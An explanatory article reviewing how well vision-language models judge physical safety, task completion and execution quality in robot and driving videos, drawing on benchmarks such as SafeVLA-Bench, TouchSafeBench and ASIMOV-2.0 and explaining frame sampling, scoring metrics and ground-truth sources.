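# How well vision-language models judge physical safety and execution quality in video

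## What a model does when it judges a video of physical behaviour

A vision-language model (VLM) is a large neural network that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Developers of robots and driverless cars use VLMs to review recordings. They give the model a clip, such as a robot arm putting away dishes or a car at a junction, and ask in ordinary words whether anything went wrong, such as a collision, a near miss (a close approach without contact), a dropped cup or an unfinished task. A VLM used this way is called a judge. A judge that works while the behaviour is happening and can raise an alarm is called a monitor.

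The main reason to use a VLM as a judge is that one robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of rollouts (recorded attempts at a task). *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four jobs that developers now give to a VLM instead of a person. As a reward, the verdict determines which attempts a training algorithm reinforces in the policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions. As a data filter, it determines which recordings stay in a training set. For policy ranking, researchers add up the verdicts on each policy and compare the totals. As a live alarm, the verdict stops the robot or triggers another try. Developers typically treat the verdict as correct in all four jobs, so an error directly affects training, evaluation or the robot's next move.

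### How video gets into the model

A VLM processes a video as still frames. Software samples these from the clip, usually at a fixed number of frames per second (fps). A neural network called a vision encoder then divides each frame into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small second network converts these lists into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model produces its answer from these visual tokens and the tokens of the written question.

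A few settings determine how much detail survives. In the open-weight models that *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, each 2×2 block of patch features becomes one token. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives a patch size of 16 by 16 pixels for an encoder that starts from Qwen3-VL's, so a merged token at that size covers 32 by 32 pixels. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), a study of how to compress video input, ran Qwen3-VL at 2 fps, with each pair of consecutive frames sharing at most 196 tokens. A full second of video therefore has to fit into roughly a 14-by-14 grid. The gap between a gripper and the cup beside it may be a few pixels wide, much smaller than one cell.

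The order of the tokens does not show how many seconds into the video an event happens, so MOSS-VL writes the time as text before every frame, and Qwen3-VL does so before every group of frames. A judge can use these timestamps when it reports, for example, a collision at seven seconds.

Google's Gemini models sample video at 1 fps by default, according to its developer documentation. Each frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise, and a timestamp is added every second. A one-minute clip therefore comes to about 4,000 or 15,500 visual tokens. Sampling is sparse because sending all 1,800 frames of a minute filmed at 30 fps would take about 464,000 tokens at the higher setting, nearly half the capacity of a model that accepts a million. The documentation advises putting the question after the video and warns that fast action may lose detail at 1 fps. Developers can raise the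 rate.

*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a newer alternative to fixed sampling, in which the model selects parts of the video and reloads them at a higher frame rate. Doshi and Lučić say that sampling at 1 fps easily misses split-second changes, and they report accuracy gains of up to 7%. The gains are largest on long videos, though, and fixed sampling at 1 fps remains the default.

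Studies that compare judges rarely give them all the video in the same form. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, is typical. GPT-5 received time-stamped stills at 1 fps, InternVL3.5 received 32 frames regardless of the video's length, Qwen3-VL received 2 fps, and Gemini received the video file itself. Model rankings therefore partly reflect input settings. In *Moment-Video*, a test of questions about very brief events, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of three Seed-2.0 models changed once all three had the same 1-fps input with a 64-frame cap.

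### What falls between the frames

Suppose the frames are Δ seconds apart and a contact lasts d seconds, with d shorter than Δ. If the contact is equally likely to begin at any moment between two frames, a frame lands inside it only when it begins less than d seconds before that frame. The chance of catching it is

p = d / Δ.

If 32 frames are spread evenly over 60 seconds, the interval between frames (Δ) is 1.875 seconds. A contact whose duration (d) is 0.2 seconds then appears in a frame with probability d / Δ = 0.2 / 1.875, or about one time in ten. Once d reaches Δ, the contact is certain to appear in at least one frame. A judge would need two frames of the same contact to tell a moving push from a resting touch. The chance of getting two is zero until d exceeds Δ, and then rises as (d − Δ) / Δ until d reaches 2Δ.

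| Sampling | Gap Δ | 0.05 s contact | 0.2 s contact | 1 s contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames over 60 s | 1.875 s | 3% | 11% | 53% |
| 1 fps | 1 s | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 fps | 0.5 s | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| 5 fps | 0.2 s | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 fps | 0.0625 s | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The two short durations in the table are realistic. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) logged simulated robot arms 20 times a second and measured how long each excessive force lasted. In episodes that broke a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit had a median of one step (0.05 seconds) in tabletop tasks and four steps (0.2 seconds) in kitchen tasks.

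The effects of an impact can last much longer than the impact itself. In the same logs, an object that the robot had knocked out of place stayed displaced for a median of more than two seconds, and a held object that tilted too far stayed tilted for between one and three seconds. A model judging the video at 1 fps would probably get a frame of the displaced bowl but none of the impact. If the arm presses hard against a cupboard and nothing moves, the contact leaves no visible effect for the model to find.

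The formula also overstates what the judge can detect, because it counts only whether a frame exists. Liu and colleagues tested whether models use the frames they get. In a sample of their questions, 87.7% of the decisive events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models answered 39.6% of all 1,000 questions correctly, while people answered 84.3% of a 200-question sample correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at 1 fps to 38.3% at 5 fps, but was 36.3% at 8 fps. Human reviewers checked the frames that open-weight models had received at 8 fps and found enough evidence to answer in at least 278 of 300 cases. The models answered only 21 to 32% of those cases correctly.

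*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on synthetic clips of a ball bouncing off walls, where the exact time of every contact is known. The model counted the contacts correctly in 19.6% of clips at 1 fps and in 29.3% at 4 fps. But the share of real contacts that it listed at the right time fell from 31.5% to 3.3%, so nearly all the correct counts at 4 fps came without a correct list of contacts. The same model reliably counted up to 12 changes of a display that stayed changed, provided they came no faster than one a second, but it could not reliably count even one blink. This suggests that a model judging physical behaviour will do better on lasting consequences than on the contacts that caused them.

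### Completed, safe, done well

A model may be asked to judge whether a task was completed, whether it was done safely, or whether it was done well, and "failure" can refer to any of the three. A robot can put a bottle on a rack but slam it into a shelf on the way. It can also give up after ten seconds without touching anything, which is safe but leaves the task incomplete.

*SafeVLA-Bench* puts numbers on the gap between completion and safety. No VLM does the judging there. Fan and colleagues ran robot policies in two existing simulators, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), kept each simulator's own test of success, and added explicit safety clauses that a program checks against the simulator's records. There are eight families of clause:

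- contact force between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, or at any recorded contact, with a ceiling of 200 newtons in each case
- movement of an object that is not part of the task (5 millimetres)
- tilt of a held object in transit (15 degrees)
- downward slip of an object in the grip (2 centimetres)
- torque in a joint (87 newton-metres)
- contact of the arm with itself

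For a clause that sets a ceiling c on a signal x(t), the margin is the smallest value of c − x(t) over the rollout. The rollout counts as safe if every clause that applies to the task has a margin of zero or more, so a single step above a ceiling is enough to fail. Clauses that contradict the task do not apply. For example, a limit on tilt does not apply when a robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack. With a ceiling of 200 newtons, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both fail, so Fan and colleagues also compute a severity score to distinguish them. They divide the overshoot by a fixed scale (200 newtons for forces) and cap the result at 1, which gives 0.005 for the 201-newton contact and 1 for the 500-newton contact.

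In the kitchen tasks, where each of nine policies ran 900 rollouts, 38% to 56% of successful rollouts broke at least one clause. Policies that succeeded more often were no safer. Among the five policies that shared one set of starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe rollouts stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Violations were less common in the tabletop tasks, but fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still had 18% to 28% unsafe rollouts. Success and safety are related, since 58% of failed rollouts in the pooled results broke a clause, compared with 22% of successful ones, but the other 42% of failed rollouts had no violation.

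The 38 to 56% range depends on where the limits are set. Averaged over the nine kitchen policies, 45.9% of successes were unsafe under the 200-newton force limit, but the figure would be 71.1% at 100 newtons and 25.5% at 500. The 200-newton limit is borrowed from a standard for contact between robots and people, and the simulations contain no people. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke a clause, which may be due more to the task than to the policies. The existence of a gap between success and safety is better supported than its exact size. When Fan and colleagues ignored all force peaks shorter than two steps, 26 to 46% of kitchen successes were still unsafe. In their small trial on a real low-cost arm, 4 of 26 successful rollouts were unsafe. In each, the package slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box, so a judge asked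 only about completion would be right to pass it.

Execution quality, the subject of the third question, is how well the robot carried out the task, apart from whether it finished. It covers smoothness, wasted time and unwanted contact, so it partly overlaps with safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* records smoothness but leaves it out of the safety score. A robot that grasps a cup on the fourth try and carries it jerkily to the shelf has completed the task and broken nothing, but few people would want to train another robot on the recording. *RoboGrade* (2026), a benchmark of execution quality, points out that failures also differ in quality, depending on how far the robot got and whether the scene it left is recoverable.

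### Scoring a judge

In a hypothetical set of 100 rollouts, 80 are failures and 20 are successes, and a "failure" verdict counts as an alarm. One judge answers "failure" every time. Another correctly flags 60 of the 80 failures and wrongly flags 4 of the 20 successes.

| Measure | Always "failure" | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Precision: share of alarms that are right | 0.80 | 0.94 |
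| Recall: share of failures flagged | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Macro-F1: mean of the F1 for each class | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate: share of successes flagged | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of the accuracies on each class | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The judge that ignores the video wins on accuracy, recall and F1. Balanced accuracy exposes it, because with two classes any fixed answer scores exactly 0.50, however lopsided the set. Such judges exist. Among the thirteen that Navasardyan and colleagues tested, RoboFAC-7B, a model trained specifically to detect robot failures, flagged every clip in a subset that contained only failures, and had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.51 on the rest. (Where the comparison is with a human rater, some studies use Cohen's kappa, which is agreement after subtracting what chance would produce.)

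Precision depends heavily on how common failures are, and for a live alarm this matters more than anything else in the table. Suppose the second judge watches 1,000 rollouts, of which only 20 go wrong. It flags 15 of those 20, along with 196 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 0.94 to 0.07, although its recall, false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy are unchanged.

Safety studies use harmless clips in place of successes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of those clips that the judge labels dangerous.

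### Where the correct answers come from

All of these measures need ground truth, the label that a study scores the judge against. This label comes from a simulator, a sensor, a human annotator or how the clip was made, and each source can be wrong in a different way.

A simulator directly records the exact position of every object and the force at every contact, without relying on a camera. The forces are less trustworthy than the positions. Fan and colleagues point out that their physics engine, MuJoCo, computes contact once per time step, which smooths short, hard impacts and makes their recorded size depend partly on the software. A simulator also cannot label anything that nobody modelled. *SafeVLA-Bench*, for example, has no clause for spilled liquid, heat or closeness to people.

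Sensors on a real robot measure real forces, but only some of them. A force sensor at the wrist measures forces on the hand and the object it holds, after calibration and a correction for that object's weight. If the robot pushes a pan into a glass, no sensor mounted on the robot can measure the contact between the pan and the glass. Detecting that an object that isn't part of the task has moved 5 millimetres requires cameras or motion capture, because the robot's force and joint sensors can't detect it.

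Human annotators can label almost any recording, which is why most real-world sets rely on them. They usually work from the same video as the judge, so their labels also miss whatever the camera missed. In the trial on the real arm, one of the researchers labelled each rollout once, from two camera views. Video was sufficient for only two of the eight clause families, and even for those an object had to move or tip visibly, which was a coarser criterion than in simulation. Annotators also make mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues used 2,197 clips with labels from the original collectors. They inspected about a quarter of the clips and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels, but they do not describe a similar check of the rest.

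The last source is construction, in which a researcher alters a successful recording so that the arm goes to the wrong object, or pairs an unaltered success with a different instruction. Either change makes "failure" the correct label. This takes little effort and gives good control over what goes wrong, but Navasardyan and colleagues argue that the edit may leave a visible trace, and a judge can then score well by recognising the trace. For that reason, three quarters of the failures in *FailBench* are ones that happened on their own. These tend to look less dramatic, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole or a gripper that appears closed but holds nothing.

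## Simulated collisions with exact records of contact

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) uses a simulator's contact records to build TouchSafeBench, which tests whether a VLM can tell from a few images that a robot is touching something or is about to. The highest macro-F1 among three models was 56.2 out of 100 for contact in progress and 51.2 for imminent contact. A human expert with four camera views scored 74.1 and 75.3, respectively.

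### How TouchSafeBench works

The recordings come from Habitat 3.0, a simulator of furnished homes that a robot shares with a moving human figure. The robot is a model of Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has four legs and an arm. In half of the episodes it follows the person, and in the other half the two of them move household objects. Combining 49 scenes, 2 tasks, 10 random starts and 3 human appearances gave 2,940 episodes. The median episode lasts 552 steps, about 18 seconds.

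At every step the simulator records where the robot and the person are, whether the robot is touching the scene (walls, furniture, objects) and whether it is touching the person. A test clip consists of images from three time points in an episode. The first task asks about the current state, and the contact records determine the correct answer:

- safe operation, if there is no contact
- scene collision, if the robot is touching the scene
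- human collision, if the robot is touching the person

The second task asks for a warning. Its correct answer depends on what happens after the last image:

- human collision imminent, if contact with the person follows
- scene collision imminent, if contact with the scene follows within 30 steps (about a second) and contact with the person does not
- no risk, in all other cases

For collisions with humans, the images come from 5 to 20 steps (0.17 to 0.67 seconds) before contact. Even a perfect answer would leave the robot very little time to stop.

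Each task has 450 clips, 150 per class. A judge that always gave the same answer would get a third of them right and have a macro-F1 of 16.7.

Some of the harmless clips are near misses, in which the robot and the person come within 1.5 metres of each other without touching. Wang and colleagues label these safe. The distance runs between the centres of the two bodies, so a near miss can still leave more than half a metre of clear space. The false-alarm rate comes from the near misses in the warning task:

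false-alarm rate = near misses answered "scene collision imminent" or "human collision imminent" / all near misses

The contact records are exact only in a limited sense. They do not record force, so a brush against a door frame counts the same as a hard impact. A physics engine can also report a contact that never happened. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced failed robot episodes to the PhysX engine, which reported that a can overlapped a basket's wall by about two centimetres when the two were not touching. The fault appeared in other benchmarks, mostly with thin-walled containers, so it is not evidence that TouchSafeBench's labels are wrong.

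### Scores by model and view

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model with extra training on spatial and physical reasoning for robots. The table gives their results with ordinary colour images. "Two cameras" means one on the robot's gripper and one on the person's head. "Four cameras" adds two overhead cameras, one following the robot and the other the person. "Map" means a single floor plan with both paths drawn on it.

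| Judge | Input | Current state, macro-F1 | Scene collision, F1 | Warning, macro-F1 | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Two cameras | 50.9 | 34.7 | 41.1 | 77.3% |
| | Four cameras | 56.2 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| | Map | 37.3 | 20.9 | 50.7 | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two cameras | 46.8 | 42.1 | 48.0 | 64.0% |
| | Four cameras | 51.2 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| | Map | 39.2 | 35.9 | 49.9 | 28.0% |
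| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Two cameras | 49.6 | 39.8 | 42.3 | 34.0% |
| | Four cameras | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| | Map | 24.2 | 8.6 | 39.6 | 6.0% |
| Human expert | Two cameras | 58.3 | 34.2 | 59.9 | 46.9% |
| | Four cameras | 74.1 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

(The scene-collision column is for the current-state task.)

The models' macro-F1 scores are uncertain by about 5 points either way. The false-alarm rates are much noisier, and Wang and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below about 20 points. GPT-5.5's two-camera rate of 77.3% also looks inconsistent with the 50 near misses they report, because no whole number of clips out of 50 gives that percentage. It does equal 116 out of 150, and the warning task has 150 harmless clips in total, so the rate may include the easy clips as well as the near misses.

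The models made opposite errors in the two tasks. When judging the current state, they tended to answer "safe". Averaged over the test conditions, they were right on 79% of near misses and 76% of the easier safe clips, but on only 39% of human collisions and 21% of scene collisions. In the warning task, they tended to warn, and were right on only 44% of near misses and 39% of the easier safe clips. Both tasks select near misses by the same rule, so the reversal is probably due more to the question than to the footage.

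A similar test of robot arms fits this pattern. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) showed eleven VLMs images of a simulated tabletop from two cameras and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, such as a wine bottle. The question was about the present, and most of the models erred towards "no". Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did best, correctly judging 95% of the 250 harmless images but only 56% of the 250 violations. GPT-5.5 got 91% and 53%. Two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos v3 Super, detected no violations. Tabbara and colleagues published in August 2026, three months after the model versions in TouchSafeBench were current, but tested no newer models from Google or OpenAI. Later models may do better on both tests.

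### Why scene collisions are harder

The lower score on scene collisions (21%, compared with 39% on human collisions) is surprising, because scene collisions should be easier to recognise in these clips. Contact with the scene can appear in all three images, but contact with a person appears only in the last one because the simulator ends the episode when the robot touches the person.

A flaw in the labels can lower the models' scores. In 22 of the 150 scene-collision clips, the robot also touches the person, but "human collision" counts as a wrong answer. Even if the models got all 22 wrong, their average accuracy on the other 128 would be only about 25%.

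Part of the problem seems to be that the models tend to name the person as the hazard. In about half of the errors on scene-collision clips in the warning task, the models warned about the person when the robot was heading for a wall or furniture. However, all the scene-collision clips come from one kind of navigation, because every episode in which the robot follows the person contains a scene collision and none of the object-moving episodes does.

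### Why depth images did not help

A depth image gives the distance from the camera to each visible point, which could help a model detect contact. Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of input with the two cameras. They used colour images, exact depth from the simulator, and depth that another network estimated from the colour image. They showed each kind of depth in grey and in false colour, with and without the colour image.

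GPT-5.5's macro-F1 on the current state fell from 50.9 with colour images to 38.3 with exact depth alone, and to 32.0 with exact depth in false colour. With both colour images and depth, it scored 51.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed little across these inputs. On warnings, false-colour depth raised GPT-5.5 from 41.1 to 46.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 48.0 to 51.2, the best warning score in Wang and colleagues' camera tests. Gains of that size are hard to tell from noise, and the same input lowered Gemini Robotics-ER from 42.3 to 38.0.

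Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a depth image shows how far a surface is from the lens, whereas contact depends on how far it is from the robot's body. To convert one distance to the other, a model would have to know where the camera sits on the robot and how far the body extends in each direction. The prompt gives only the robot's approximate size and the position of the gripper camera. The images are also coarse, dividing 10 metres into 255 steps of about 4 centimetres, so a surface that touches the robot and one 2 centimetres away can look identical.

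Depth does predict collisions when a program does the geometry. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied robots that follow spoken-style directions through Habitat scenes. Their program combined depth from a ring of twelve cameras into a point cloud and computed the gap that the robot's next step forward would leave. Using this gap to predict whether the robot would collide within its next three actions gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 on their main benchmark. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.) These scores are not directly comparable with those from TouchSafeBench, because the program used twelve cameras rather than two and the scenes had no moving people. The program was also given the size of the robot's body, which the VLMs had to infer.

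The format in which a model receives depth information also matters. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown*, Vo, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B which of two things in a still image was closer. Replacing the photograph with a depth map from a real sensor raised accuracy from 75.5% to 89.8% on one set of indoor scenes. Replacing it with a depth map estimated from the photograph lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 53.2% on another set. When they kept the photograph and added the estimate as a sentence, such as "the chair appears closer than the table", the sentence helped wherever the estimates reliably ordered the objects by distance.

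Vo and colleagues also found that a simple linear readout could recover depth from the first layer of the language model with little error, but its error was twelve times as large at the last layer. A more complex readout still worked at the last layer, so the model had kept the information in a form that was harder to use.

In TouchSafeBench, models did no better with exact depth than with estimated depth, so poor depth estimates can't be the main problem. On the current state, GPT-5.5 scored 38.3 with exact depth and 38.7 with estimated depth, and Gemini Robotics-ER scored 42.3 and 42.4. Wang and colleagues did not test giving the models the distances in words.

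### What extra cameras and a map changed

The two-camera condition is difficult because a scrape along the robot's side can easily happen out of view. The gripper camera sits about 30 centimetres above the floor and looks forward, and the person's head camera shows the robot only when the person faces it. According to *Habitat 3.0* (2023), the paper that describes the simulator, Spot also has five pairs of colour and depth cameras around its body, but TouchSafeBench uses none of them.

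The two overhead cameras raised current-state macro-F1 by 5.3 points for GPT-5.5 and 4.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gain was on contact with the person, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 rose from 50.0 to 68.2. Its F1 on scene contact rose only from 42.1 to 46.4. Gemini Robotics-ER got slightly worse with four colour views but gained 11 points with four false-colour depth views. Going from two false-colour depth views to four raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's false-alarm rate from 62% to 88%.

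The map, by contrast, cut false alarms sharply for all three models, to 34%, 28% and 6%, and raised GPT-5.5's warning score by almost 10 points. This makes sense, since two diverging paths on a floor plan are easy to recognise as harmless, while a person who fills a low camera's view looks close no matter which way the robot is going. But the map was poor at showing contact in progress. It marks only the centre of each body, so a model has to infer the outline of a robot one metre long and half a metre wide from a blue marker to tell whether the robot is touching a table. The positions on the map also come straight from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate them from its own map and a system that tracks people, and Wang and colleagues did not test how errors in those estimates would affect the result.

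### Fewer false alarms from a robotics model

With two cameras, Gemini Robotics-ER raised false alarms on 34% of near misses, compared with 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With false-colour depth, its rate fell to 14%. Its macro-F1 was no better, because it also missed more real dangers. Its F1 on imminent human collisions was 42.3, compared with 59.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53.3 for GPT-5.5. The trade-off was even clearer with the map, where Gemini Robotics-ER had a false-alarm rate of 6% and an F1 of 8.5 on imminent scene collisions.

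So the model seems to have a higher threshold for flagging a clip as dangerous, but is no better at telling dangerous clips from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its robotics training, which is plausible, but they compared three finished models that may differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare the same model with and without that training. In Tabbara and colleagues' test, the same tendency not to flag harmless scenes accompanied the highest overall accuracy of the eleven models (76%), so it isn't always a handicap.

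### Two errors in the models' explanations

The models had to explain their answers and estimate distances before giving a final label. Wang and colleagues sorted the faulty explanations into seven types, two of which account for many of the missed scene collisions.

In the first, a wall fills the gripper camera's view and the simulator has recorded a collision. The model describes the wall correctly but concludes that the robot is not touching it, reasoning that the camera is at the front of the robot and the body is some way behind. The prompt does describe the body as extending behind the gripper, but it also identifies the gripper and arm as part of the robot, which the model's reasoning omits.

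The second error is requiring the wrong evidence of contact. The model describes the robot as extremely close to a doorway, then answers "safe" because it detects no overlap, deformation or pushed object. A robot that touches a solid door frame produces none of these, so a model that requires them will miss nearly every light contact, even if it perceives the scene accurately.

False alarms often come from a simpler mistake, in which the model assumes that a person who looks close is about to be hit, even when they are standing still or walking away. The models did best in extreme cases, such as when a surface completely blocked the gripper camera at almost zero depth. A model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, so these cases are more useful for deciding what to test next than for diagnosing errors.

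A badly written prompt could also lower the scores. Wang and colleagues tried three other versions with GPT-5.5 on 120 clips per task, and the largest improvement in accuracy was 3.3 points, well within the noise. Asking for the answer alone, without distances or explanations, lowered the score on the current state by 5.8 points. All the versions used three still images and a choice of three answers, so the check does not cover every way of asking.

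### What a person could see in the same clips

One expert labelled all 900 clips once, without seeing the correct answers. The expert saw 600 clips with two cameras and the other 300 with four. The expert beat every model on accuracy and macro-F1 in both tasks and both camera conditions. On warnings with four cameras, the expert scored 75.3 and the best model scored 48.9.

On scene contact with two cameras, however, the expert's F1 was only 34.2. GPT-5.5 scored 34.7, and both Gemini models scored higher. No camera covers the whole robot, and light contact often leaves no visible trace, so a low score here is weak evidence of how well a model reasons. With four cameras, the expert scored 60.2 and the best model scored 46.4, which is better evidence of a weakness in the models.

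Other simulation studies have found the same limit. Tabbara and colleagues found that when a robot arm and an obstacle overlap in the picture, the image alone may not show whether they are touching or one is behind the other. For *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark of safe manipulation, reviewers watched 240 simulated rollouts and labeled each safe or unsafe. An automatic check based on the simulator matched their labels with 96% precision and 99% recall. Even so, the paper uses the human labels only as a consistency check, because brief contacts and small gaps are hard to see in rendered video. Those reviewers had the video and the safety rule for each task, while the TouchSafeBench expert had three stills per clip.

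The human reference is weak because it comes from a single expert. The expert did the two-camera clips before or after the four-camera clips in a fixed order, so some of the improvement between them may be due to practice. The false-alarm rates are based on very few clips, since 46.9% and 22.2% are consistent with 15 out of 32 and 4 out of 18. The prompt may also contain an unintended clue because it lists the step numbers of the three images. On the current-state task, these numbers are consecutive for human collisions and spread out for safe clips, which an attentive person could have noticed. The models were given the same numbers and still recognised only 39% of those collisions, so they apparently made little use of them.

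### The same test on real recordings

All of these results come from rendered images, and models might fail on them because they look artificial. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on *THÖR-MAGNI* (2024), a set of real indoor recordings in which a wheeled robot drives among walking people. A motion-capture system measured the positions, and the images came from a camera on a participant's head. The recordings contain no physical contact, so Wang and colleagues asked about distance instead and counted anything under 1 metre between the robot and the participant as a near-collision. Clips in which the robot's closest distance was between 1 and 1.5 metres served as near misses.

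| | Current distance | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy (guessing scores 50%) | 52% | 66% |
| False alarms on near misses | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Correlation of estimated and measured distance | 0.24 | 0.44 |

GPT-5.5 did no better than guessing on current distance. In 20 images the robot was more than 2 metres away, and the model estimated less than 1 metre in six of them. Its final answers followed from its own estimates in 49 of 50 clips, so it applied the rule correctly to wrong distances. It did better on approaches, possibly because those images were half a second apart instead of a tenth, which makes a robot's growing size easier to see. It never reported a contact that had not happened.

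The replication makes it unlikely that rendering alone causes the poor distance judgements. It does not test the models' weakest point, since nothing in these recordings touches a wall or a table. With only 50 clips, the accuracy is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so even the 66% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Wang and colleagues add that the participants could see the robot and kept out of its way, which probably made the clips easier than real traffic.

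Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) included some real contact in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. They tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 34,912 frames from robots driving near people and obstacles. The models labelled each frame safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In one of the three datasets, the correct label was unsafe if the robot's bumper sent a signal or a person was closer than 0.6 metres. The other two datasets used distance alone.

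Farooq and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, input and number of past frames, and no combination recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The best overall accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 71.6% for answering "safe" every time. They also gave the models readings from the robot's laser scanner and motion sensors, including the distance to the nearest obstacle. With 32 frames of history, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's recall on potentially unsafe frames from 31% to 50%, but recall on unsafe frames stayed close to zero.

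These models are small, and Qwen2.5-VL is a generation older than the Qwen3-VL models that Tabbara and colleagues tested. The prompt also described an unsafe state as contact or "extreme proximity" without giving a distance. Some of the misses may therefore be frames in which a person stood half a metre away and the model called the situation potentially unsafe, which many people would consider fair.

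## Generated videos of household danger, and whether the warning comes in time

Many household accidents involve no collision. A robot that puts a sealed container in a microwave or tips frozen food into hot oil touches only the things it is meant to touch, so a simulator's contact records would show nothing wrong. Testing whether a VLM recognises such dangers requires video of them, but real footage is scarce because few homes have robots and some dangers, such as a small child swallowing a pill, can't be staged. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) argue that waiting for reports of real accidents caused by AI would yield little data while people came to serious harm, so they generated their footage with AI.

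*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses generated videos of accidents caused by a household robot. It also measures when each warning comes, because a warning after the damage is useless and one that comes too early stops a robot that has done nothing wrong.

### From an injury report to a video

Both groups started from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, a US government database of cases from about 100 hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments. It grows by about 500,000 cases a year, each with a short narrative and a diagnostic code. The narratives include accidents that a researcher might never think of, such as a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case.

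Jindal and colleagues took narratives from 2023 and rebalanced them across the diagnostic codes so that common injuries did not dominate. A language model turned each narrative into a short scene, which a second model could criticise and send back for changes. The first model then wrote a prompt for Veo 3, Google's video generator, which produced clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation becomes unsafe.

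Pu and colleagues combined the injury reports with a list of household hazards from Gemini 3 Pro and spread them across six areas of the home: bedroom, bathroom, living room, dining room, study and balcony. The kitchen is not included, although several of their examples involve a microwave or a pan of oil. Veo 3.1 generated some of the 438 videos. The rest come from BEHAVIOR, a household-task simulator, where the researchers reused dangerous moments from existing recordings and made new ones by manually controlling a simulated robot.

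### What ASIMOV-2.0 measured

ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark by Jindal and colleagues, has text, video and image parts. They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that were current in September 2025.

| Part | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text (319 scenes) | Pick the most likely injury from four options | 92.3% on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| | Recognise whether the injury would be highly severe | 88.7% on average for the same three |
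| | Judge how a proposed action changes the risk | 74% for the top models |
| | Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% for the top models |
| Video (287 clips) | Recognise the risk | 40 points below text for GPT-5, 27 for Claude Opus 4.1, a modest drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| | Give the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury | Mean error of 0.75 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
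| Images (164) | Point to objects that the robot can handle within a stated limit, such as 10 kilograms per arm | 38.6% to 75% of answers included a forbidden object |

GPT-5 scored above 90% on text and 40 points lower on video, which puts its video score between 50% and 60%. A lack of knowledge about what causes injuries can't explain a drop that large. If a child is putting a pill in their mouth, for example, a written description already mentions the pill, the mouth and the child's age, but a model watching the video first has to find the pill, which may be only a few pixels wide.

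The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The text and video parts use different scenes, and those in the videos may be harder. Google's models also helped write the scenes and generated all the footage, which could make the clips easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for its competitors. Jindal and colleagues instead suggest that the models differ so much because their developers train on very different amounts of video.

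Smaller models matter here because a robot that watches continuously needs fast answers. On picking the injury from text, GPT-5-mini scored 20 points below GPT-5, but the even smaller GPT-5-nano, oddly, scored only 5 points below. On severity, they scored 19 and 17 points below GPT-5, respectively.

The image part tests whether a model's answers stay within a robot's limits, which is closer to planning than to judging a recording. Questions about the shape and type of gripper were probably not much harder than the rest, although Jindal and colleagues report the highest errors for them. Their figures give each category's share of all violations, and this category has the most questions (37 of 164, or 23%). It accounts for 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's.

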